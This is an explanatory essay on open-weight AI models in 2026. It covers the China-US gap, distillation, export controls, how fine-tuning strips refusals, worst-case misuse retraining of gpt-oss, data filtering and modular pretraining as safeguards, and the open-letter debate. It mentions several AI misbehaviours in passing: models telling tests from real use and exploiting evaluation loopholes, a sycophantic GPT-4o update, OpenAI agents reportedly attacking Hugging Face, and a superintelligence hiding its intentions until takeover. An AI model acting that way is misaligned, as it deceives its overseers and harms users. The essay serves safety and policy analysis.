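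Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3% in October. These percentages depend heavily on how hard the test is. In Moonshot's comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 91.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, only 3% less than GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.1%. On a test of very long programming tasks, it scored 13% against 39%, which is 67% less. Both models are close to the maximum score on the science questions, so there is little room for a difference.

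By late November the gap looked much wider. In August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had each scored 60 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 63. Tom's Hardware reports that the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, now had 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. These figures aren't comparable with August's, because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, says the new tests include questions that developers haven't seen. If so, part of the apparent widening comes from the weakness on private tests that Epoch AI had warned about, which the older index didn't show, and the rest comes from newer closed models.

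The two articles also disagree about what people can download. Tom's Hardware calls K3.1 Pro an open-weight model. Banyan Hill gives Moonshot's newer model 46 points but says the best models with public weights scored 32, which implies that Moonshot hadn't released the weights. The nine-month figure is a guess about what tighter controls might do, and Tom's Hardware gives no calculation for it.

As of autumn 2026, Chinese open-weight models are probably six or seven months behind the best closed models, and further behind on unfamiliar problems. But a model can be just as far behind as its predecessor was and still be far more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardly anyone used R1 for commercially valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

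### Distillation and other ways to follow

Developers who are behind can catch up by distilling a stronger model. They send it many questions, collect its answers and train their own model to give similar ones. If they can also see the stronger model's reasoning, their model can learn how to work through a problem. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples or having a weak model find good solutions by trial and error. Distillation helps mainly with post-training, in which developers teach a model to do particular kinds of work, and much less with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

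American companies say that Chinese developers distill their models without permission. Anthropic said in September that it had stopped distillation efforts by several Chinese companies, including Z.ai and Moonshot, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's improvement and credits a new architecture, which it says makes training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's.

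Both accounts could be partly true, but outsiders can't check either because Moonshot hasn't published its training data and the American companies haven't published their full logs. With a fully open model such as Olmo, anyone could search the training data for another model's answers.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them at all. On this estimate, following saves them about seven months, only part of which comes from distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A follower can use methods that others have already shown to work, buy the same training tasks later for less, read researchers' blog posts or steal secrets. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also shows how much a company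 can gain from post-training on tasks its own agents built, though Z.ai hasn't disclosed enough to rule out help from other models' answers.

The American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation. They hide most of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described further measures in October. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is now struggling with these defences. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences would probably affect some Chinese companies soonest, because they slow the smaller updates between flagship models.

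Delaying a model's release also makes it harder for other developers to catch up. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Open-weight models would then fall further behind the best existing models, while appearing to keep up with those on sale.

### Who controls the supply

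The Chinese government can stop a company from publishing weights at any time. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster concludes that it didn't see any of them as an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable.

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export limits on AI. Ding and Anderson report for Bloomberg that the draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. It could also restrict the overseas use of language models that officials judge "world-leading". If the proposal takes effect in this form, it would matter most for the strongest models, because publishing weights on a public website makes them available abroad. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*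 (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so now.

The companies became more cautious at about the same time. Alibaba released its new flagship, Qwen 4, only as an online service. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with the draft, but Alibaba also had commercial reasons to keep Qwen 4 closed. It had done the same with its largest model in September 2025, Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Alibaba's service.

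The US government also controls part of the supply, because it can limit access to American chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips have been renting them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. According to VOA, guidance from 1 December gives some operators that already do this until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and the department will decide case by case.

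VOA cites a Reuters report of 26 November, based on unnamed sources, that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. One source said the new restrictions could delay its release from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was only a week old by then, so it can't have caused much of the existing delay unless data centres had cut Z.ai off in advance. Another unnamed person said Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could take more than a year each if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

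Chinese chips could eventually replace the rented ones, and Z.ai and DeepSeek already work with Huawei. But according to figures in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's newest chip does roughly 18 to 25 times as many low-precision operations a second as Huawei's upcoming chip. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, though he thinks the switch to Chinese chips could leave China less exposed to foreign restrictions later.

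American companies could fill some of the gap. Meta was once the main supplier of open-weight models, with its Llama series, but it offered its April 2026 flagship, Muse Spark, only as a service. It partly returned in August by releasing the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model cited in *AMIGO* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents. Muse Glimmer is one twenty-fifth the size of GLM-5.3, so it can't replace the largest Chinese models. Another American company, Thinking Machines, recently released Inkling 2 Mini, which scores the same as a small Qwen model, according to Tom's Hardware. Users of the largest open-weight models therefore depend much more on a few Chinese companies than users of small models do.

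Most people also download these models from one website, Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. Nvidia has a good reason to keep that promise, because people who run their own models need chips. But a company that sells most of the hardware would then decide which models to host and on what terms. The US government could have ordered Hugging Face to remove Chinese models even before the purchase, because it was already an American company. Other sites could host copies, though users would have to find them and check that nobody had tampered with the files.

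### If the releases stop

People who have downloaded K3 can keep using it. Moonshot can't recall their copies, and the licence has no end date or clause letting the company withdraw it. This independence is useful in an emergency. The Stack reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, government restrictions kept Hugging Face from using Anthropic's newest models to respond, so it used GLM-5.2.

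Few people can run the largest models themselves. K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, so just storing them in memory would require at least six of Nvidia's newest chips, which hold 288 GB each, or 49 gaming cards with 32 GB each. Webster writes that the hardware for running the most capable models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. Everyone else has to rent access. Seven companies offered K3 through the online marketplace OpenRouter on the day of its release, mostly at Moonshot's own prices. Users can therefore choose a supplier, but under the licence any supplier with more than $20 million in revenue needs Moonshot's agreement.

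A downloaded model keeps its abilities but falls behind newer models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. The best open-weight model was about 8 points behind on average in early 2026. If nobody improved it and the best score kept rising at that rate, it would be about 21 points behind a year later, roughly the difference between GPT-4o in November 2024 and GPT-5. The old model would also lack information about new software and recent events unless its users supplied it.

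A fork can slow this down. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, so anyone could legally have done what Z.ai did to make GLM-5.3, without paying for pretraining. But they would have needed many practice tasks, people who knew how to use them, and a great many GPUs. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about a twentieth of their compute for post-training in early 2024, but would be using more than half by the end of 2026. A group of volunteers could therefore keep a fork of GLM-5.3 working and adapt it to new uses, but they probably couldn't keep it near the frontier unless somebody gave them a large cluster.

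## Safeguards for weights that anyone can change

Users of open-weight models can keep their copies even if releases stop, which also means nobody can take back a dangerous ability once the weights are public.

Companies protect closed models in several layers. Filters screen questions and answers, account checks limit who can use the model for sensitive work, and staff search the records for signs of misuse. The model is also trained to refuse some requests, and this is the only layer contained in the weights. A developer can publish its filters too, but anyone running their own copy can switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

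Refusals are fragile because refusal training mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in place. Further training can reverse that change. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on its own harmless documents. Casper and colleagues also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

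A developer also can't correct copies it doesn't control. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same for other people's copies of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people later downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

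Some developers do little even to make their models refuse dangerous requests. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could help with weapons, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US standards agency, NIST, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, which implies that they blocked some. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted prompts designed to get around its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models did. A determined attacker could retrain the model to remove any refusals. But most people don't retrain models, so refusals can still stop casual misuse, at least until somebody publishes a modified copy.

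### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testing an open-weight model only as released therefore misses what an attacker could turn it into. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained private copies of it for misuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make one copy as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. Refusals fell to almost zero, with no loss of general ability.

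According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used these tests to find out whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI also tested whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below High, and that on most of the biology tests another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the other open-weight models, so the comparison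 probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

Training on 264 hacking challenges hardly helped. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest challenges to solve 75% of them. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Newer open-weight models are much better at long tasks, so the hacking result doesn't predict how they would perform. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

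METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine of them. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI says it has internal thresholds for a High rating in biology but hasn't published them, so outsiders can check the scores but not how OpenAI used them to reach its verdict. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication and asked for one deletion, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

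The review also left out an important risk. A biology company with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker could retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, and an attacker with much less money could then start from that version.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learns something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed text related to biological weapons. Software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. A gentler version used a small AI classifier in the last stage of training to let harmless documents back in. This filtering added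 less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subjects without lowering their scores on unrelated tests. It also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about those subjects, whereas earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

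This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive publication, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, which costs around $70 at $2 per GPU hour. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend roughly 15,000 times as much. Retraining a larger model would cost more, but probably still far less than that attacker could afford.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it. They did well on a test in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. An AI agent that can search the web could find such passages itself, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could also search for the information without the model, so the model might add little. The researchers got better protection by combining filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. But no combination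 stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

They measured knowledge with questions about facts related to biological weapons, which shows little about whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, with less success. The model was trained on about half as much biology text as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, but did about as well on biology tests. Halving the text may not be enough, because many documents repeat the same facts. Casper and colleagues think the result may depend on details of the filtering, which companies rarely publish in full.

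### Modules that a developer can remove

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument". A vaccine laboratory may need the virology knowledge that a developer wants to keep from the public, and a developer that used filtering would have to train a second model to provide it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project by the company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes an attempt to get several versions of a model from one training run.

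They gave each layer of the model a large core module and a few small extra ones, each for a particular subject. For an input $h_{\text{in}}$, the layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

$E_1$ is the core module, the other $E_i$ are the extra modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if the extra module is on and 0 if it is off. When the training software reaches a text about viruses, it always updates the virology module but updates the shared parts of the model only about half the time. Much of what the model learns about viruses therefore ends up in that module. A developer could delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users.

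Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with modules for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions. They measured how well each version predicts text on a subject. A score of 0.6 means the version does as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Part of any score comes from general knowledge of language, so the score for a removed subject never falls to zero.

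The modular models came close to separately filtered ones, and removal worked better in larger models. When half the training text had no subject labels, the modular models did much better than filtered ones, with an average score on removed subjects of 0.60 against 0.85 (lower is better). Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also picks up most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

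There is much less evidence that attackers couldn't restore a deleted module's knowledge. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and say that a stronger attacker would recover part of the ability. They also haven't tested what happens when a developer trains a modular model to follow instructions. In July 2026 Anthropic published a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that mentions modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Calling it possible is fair, because nobody has reproduced the results at the scale of a frontier model.

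### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised and rarely useful for anything else. A model can write a contract or repair a program without knowing how a particular virus spreads. Much of what a biological attacker needs to know is also in recognisable documents, which software can find and remove.

Hacking depends on much more general skills. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code carefully and notice where it does something its author didn't intend, which is also how a maintainer finds ordinary bugs. A model trained without any documents about attacks could still work out many of them from its knowledge of programming. The gpt-oss study supports this, since general weaknesses explained most of the model's failures at hacking. A developer that fixed those weaknesses to sell a better programming assistant would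 probably make the model better at hacking too. Removing enough programming knowledge to prevent hacking would make the model useless to people like curl's maintainers, who need help finding flaws before attackers do.

Modular training has the same difficulty. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap this much. They trained their cybersecurity module on academic papers, so their results show that a developer can remove much of what a model learned from such papers, but not that a developer can remove the ability to break into a computer.

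### How much a release adds

If developers can't remove a dangerous ability from a model, they have to decide whether to release the model anyway. They can judge its marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it. This risk is small if attackers can already download an equally useful model. OpenAI assessed marginal risk when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models.

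This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but a series of releases that each pass can still add up to a dangerous increase in capability. Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that is at most 5% more capable at attacks than the best open-weight model available. After ten releases at that limit, the best open model would be 63% more capable ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$) without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning how much harm a model could do regardless of what else exists.

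Comparisons with closed models have a similar weakness, because open-weight models can stay a year behind the frontier and still become more dangerous. Closed models also have filters and account checks, so even if an equally capable closed model exists, attackers may not already be able to use its abilities freely.

### An imagined release

The AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed a more complete procedure in November 2026. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) has six stages. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of Heron, a model that is very good at programming and fairly good at biology. The percentages in this example are invented because the framework sets no numerical limits.

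1. Risk identification: The company lists the ways in which publishing Heron could lead to misuse or accidents. It decides to concentrate on hacking and biological weapons, and to check whether harmless fine-tuning weakens Heron's refusals.
2. Risk thresholds: The company decides how dangerous is too dangerous. The framework tells it to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what the model can do and how well society could withstand the harm. The limit should be lower than for a closed model. The company would accept a closed model that completes 50% of a set of difficult attacks, so it chooses 30% for Heron.
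3. Risk analysis: Specialists retrain a private copy to find the worst case. Heron completes 15% of the attacks before retraining and 38% afterwards, while the best existing open-weight model, retrained in the same way, completes 33%. The company decides to judge Heron by the 38%. In biology Heron stays well below the limit, because the company filtered its training data.
4. Risk evaluation: The framework has a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or gradual release and a red zone for no release. Heron is above the company's limit but hasn't reached any of the outcomes that the framework calls unacceptable. The company puts it in the yellow zone and holds back the weights.
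5. Risk mitigation: Removing Heron's hacking ability would ruin its programming, so the company lets security teams use it through an online service for three months. They find and repair flaws in widely used software. The company decides that society can now withstand a model with Heron's abilities, and publishes the weights.
6. Risk governance: The company makes a named team responsible for incidents, publishes its test results and asks the websites that host Heron to watch for dangerous modified versions. A month later, criminals use one. The company moves Heron to the red zone, but all it can do is warn potential victims and ask the websites to delete their copies. It decides to keep the next model's weights private until it knows what its tests missed.

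Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access before it published the weights.

### What the framework cannot settle

In Heron's case, the decision to publish depends on a judgement that society has become more resilient. The framework permits this because the level of danger it accepts depends partly on how well people can defend themselves. But the company that wants to publish also makes that judgement. Three months might well be too short, since open-source maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. Legally required safety tests, which Amodei supports, could take some of this judgement away from developers, but somebody would still have to choose the limit.

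The framework leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model and causes harm. This matters because a professional team could remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people with no technical skill could then download. A developer would underestimate the danger if it considered only what an ordinary user can do, but it might never publish anything if it held itself responsible for every possible modification.

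The framework is also voluntary. If Heron's company waits and a rival publishes a similar model, the marginal risk of releasing Heron falls, even though the public is no safer. The company then has less reason to keep waiting.

Tests can also miss dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

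Concordia AI and Z.ai leave out the risk that people lose control of an AI system because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. They say they will add it if the evidence changes. But a developer that waits for evidence from its own releases will get it too late to withdraw them.

### Retraining a model's values

Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data limits the harm that people can do with the model, but it does not make the model act as its users intend. A model trained without data on viruses can still mislead people or help an employer spy on its staff. Alignment is a separate problem, concerning which goals a model pursues and whose interests it serves. Even if a developer publishes a well-aligned model, the next owner can retrain it to serve somebody else.

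The longest-lasting safeguards, which filter a model's training data, do little to preserve its behavior. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can limit a model's knowledge of whole fields of science or engineering, but doesn't durably change simpler tendencies, such as whether the model is abusive or refuses harmful requests. A developer may therefore be able to keep a published model fairly ignorant of virology, but has no comparably reliable way to keep it honest.

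People have good reasons to want the freedom to change a model's weights. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions it had avoided because of Chinese censorship, and published the result as R1 1776. Wallace and colleagues cite it as an "uncensored" model, alongside others whose refusals people had removed. A developer cannot permit one kind of retraining and prevent the other.

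Whether this freedom is egalitarian depends partly on who can use it. Anyone may retrain an open-weight model without first persuading a company, so a community whose language or beliefs the large developers ignore can make its own version. However, retraining the largest models takes expensive hardware and skilled people. Most users can therefore only choose among versions that others have made, though this still gives them more choice than a single company's model would.

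It also depends on whom the model affects. If people want a personal assistant that shares their religion or sense of humor, separate copies are fairer than a vote, because nobody has to live with the majority's choice. But if a landlord retrains a model to reject tenants who might complain, the tenants can retrain their own copies and still have no say over the landlord's. Here the freedom to retrain gives power to whoever runs the model, and only rules that bind the landlord can protect the tenants.

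A developer that keeps the weights private can forbid such uses, but it then chooses the values for everyone unless it gives the public a say in the model's rules. Modular training would make access unequal in another way, because the public would get the reduced model while the company kept the complete one and decided which laboratories could use it.

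## The 2026 open letter on open weights and the replies to it

Developers cannot reliably keep a published model's safeguards in place, so some officials have considered restricting the models themselves. In July 2026, reports suggested that the US government might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared on 24 July in his first post on X. More than 50 companies had signed the letter when the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered it, and the list later grew to about 270 companies and other organisations.

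The signers argue from the history of open-source software. Its pioneers rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code, and open-source software now supports most of the internet. The signers want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They admit that developers lose control of published weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

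The comparison with software supports only part of their case. The history of open source is good evidence that people will build useful things on free components, but weaker evidence that public scrutiny will improve a component that the public can't read or easily repair.

### What the signers could gain

Many of the signers would make money from wider use of open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips that can run models, whoever trained them. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Together AI and Fireworks AI host open-weight models for customers, so a ban on the best ones would directly hurt their business. Notion, Perplexity and Replit build products on top of models and benefit when models get cheaper. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Huang's support for open models partly to Nvidia's commercial interests.

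OpenAI and Google also signed, although they keep their best models closed. Signing required little of them, because the letter asks policymakers to act and doesn't commit any company to publishing anything. Willison (2026) was surprised that the letter defends distillation. OpenAI has complained about Chinese companies distilling its models, but the signers distinguish the general technique from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", so OpenAI can defend the technique and still object to what those companies did.

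Some signers, including the non-profits Mozilla and EleutherAI, have less obvious money at stake. The other signers' commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, but many of these companies would have signed whether or not open weights were safe, so the number of signers is weak evidence of safety.

### Competition and control

The signers' economic claims are the strongest part of the letter. Any company with servers can offer a published model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Low prices have attracted customers. Open-weight models handled 54% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a marketplace for programmers, on 25 August, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, which cites another Chinese state outlet.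 This figure covers one service on one day, and cheap models can handle most of the tokens while earning much less than half of the money.

If competition drives the price down to the cost of computing, users save money and the owners of the computers still get paid, but the company that trained the model earns almost nothing from the hosts, which makes it harder to fund the next one. The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade to keep American models coming. Laboratories would get the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks some models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, but concedes that the range of such models may be narrow.

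The signers are also right that open weights give customers more control. A company that runs its own copy can keep its data private, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. Customers can lose access to a closed model at short notice, and thezvi mentions that the US government temporarily shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 using export controls.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July it published a statement by Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

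Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the US has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or deeply repress its own people. He would fear this whether or not that government published the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army and secret police. He also worries that people will use powerful models for hacking or biological attacks. He thinks open weights increase this risk, but that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

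Anthropic therefore supports three other measures. It wants the US to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them and to crack down on smuggling. It also wants the US to act against industrial-scale distillation. Finally, it wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to go through mandatory safety tests before release. Amodei says the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

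All three measures could also help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow Chinese competitors whose models cost much less to use, and a large company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small one. Amodei answers that protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal. His opposition to a ban is some evidence for this, because a ban would protect Anthropic most directly. But if Chinese companies can't get enough chips to train new models, users of open weights will eventually have only old models, much as they would under a ban.

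The statement also doesn't address the most important case, a model that fails its tests. Amodei says that tests should show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, but he doesn't say what should happen if a model fails. Alexander similarly finds Anthropic's position ambiguous in his August essay for Astral Codex Ten. He points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's support for harmless ones leaves its position on the models people will soon be arguing over mostly unclear.

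If developers may not publish a model that fails a test, then mandatory testing is a ban on publishing dangerous models. thezvi argues that a law can't both let anyone publish any model they like, regardless of what the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks. "Pick at most one, sir," he writes. He is right if the weights alone are enough to cause the catastrophe. A law that leaves publication free could still reduce the harm in other ways, for example by paying people to repair vulnerable software, but its success would depend on those defences being good enough. A law that restricts publication wouldn't stop somebody from publishing weights in a country with no such law.

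### Single points of failure

The signers argue that closed models can also fail, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The attack on Hugging Face in July supports their argument, because OpenAI was keeping its model private and still took days to realise that its own agents were probably responsible.

Open weights remove the dependence on one operator, so they protect people well if a supplier goes bankrupt, raises prices or loses its licence. They don't protect against a fault in the model. If a thousand companies run copies of GLM-5.3, every copy has the same hidden flaws. Bostrom warned in 2017 that shared code could spread mistakes in this way. A company that runs a closed model can correct it for every customer at once, while each of the thousand companies would have to install the correction itself.

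The signers point out that thieves could also steal a closed model's weights. But publishing the weights only ensures that other people have them too.

The signers' claim about outside examiners restates Linus's law. They write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, but Amodei rejects the stronger claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. The two sides therefore disagree less than his reply suggests. Outside examiners do find faults. The Manhattan Institute reports that independent tests found Chinese models much easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards, and that several write less secure code depending on who the user is. However, researchers can often find such faults through an online service, without the weights.

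Safety researchers need a model's weights for some work, such as studying its internal processing or testing whether a safeguard survives retraining. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* argues that open weights speed up AI safety research, and that safety research benefits from them somewhat more than other AI research does. Much of this work doesn't require a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, tested their filtering method on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Restricting only the most dangerous models might therefore slow safety research fairly little, except for research on problems that appear only in the strongest models.

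### Attack and defence in cyber security

The signers rightly say that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, but defenders don't always need public weights to get them. Some companies have used Anthropic's closed models to repair their own code. Open weights matter most to defenders who can't access the best closed models, like Hugging Face in July, or whose work those models refuse to do.

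Attackers and defenders get a published model on the same day. Who benefits more depends largely on whether defenders can repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The best closed models are about six or seven months ahead of open ones at hacking, so defenders who can use a closed model can search for flaws before attackers with an open model can find them.

Six months doesn't seem to be enough for open-source software. At the rate maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported between May and November, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports. The situation is probably somewhat better than that, since maintainers presumably fix the worst flaws first. But giving everyone a better model for finding flaws would not solve a shortage of people to fix them.

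Counting reported attacks cannot settle the matter, because it will make open models look safer, compared with closed ones, than they are. A company that runs a closed model keeps records of its use and can search them for criminals, as the developers of the most popular closed models do. When someone runs an open model on a private computer, the developer gets no such records. Investigators may still connect an attack with a particular model, for instance if the attacker leaves files behind, but they will miss many cases.

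### Why biology may be different

Amodei thinks the balance between attack and defence could be much worse in biology. He worries that capable models could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon that causes a pandemic, while defence would take years.

A software company can write a patch, test it in hours and send it to millions of computers at almost no cost. A vaccine has to be tested in people before factories make billions of doses and health workers give them. Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. The first vaccine got US authorisation about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most people took much longer. If infections double every five days, they increase 64-fold in a month. An AI that designed a vaccine in an afternoon would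 shorten only the design step, which isn't the slowest part of the process.

Attackers also face physical obstacles. They have to obtain materials, grow the virus and keep it alive, and a model can only advise them. Alexander notes that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of non-state biological attacks killed no one. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, also don't scale to mass killing. Society can prepare some defences before an attack, such as having companies that make DNA to order check what customers are buying. These defences work whether the attacker's model is open or closed.

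So the case for restricting open weights is stronger in biology, but it depends on a claim about what models will be able to teach amateurs, which Amodei raises as a worry to be tested. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* gives a personal estimate that publishing models good enough to significantly help amateurs would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. It also says that losing control of far more powerful AI could kill most or all of humanity, and that open weights might reduce this risk by speeding up safety research and raising awareness of AI. On those assumptions, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of the 8 billion people alive in expectation, which equals 800 years of expected deaths from open weights. But nobody can measure such a small change in that risk, so this calculation could justify almost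 any release.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander is neutral about a ban, although he expects open weights to prove unsustainable. He thinks people hate preparing for disasters and tend to overreact once one has started, so it makes sense to fight for restrictions in advance only if the first warning would come too late. He thinks this is true of an AI takeover, because a very intelligent AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He expects hacking to give enough warning, by causing some billions of dollars of damage and then a panic. He expects biological attacks to give a warning too, because AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would be enough for governments to act.

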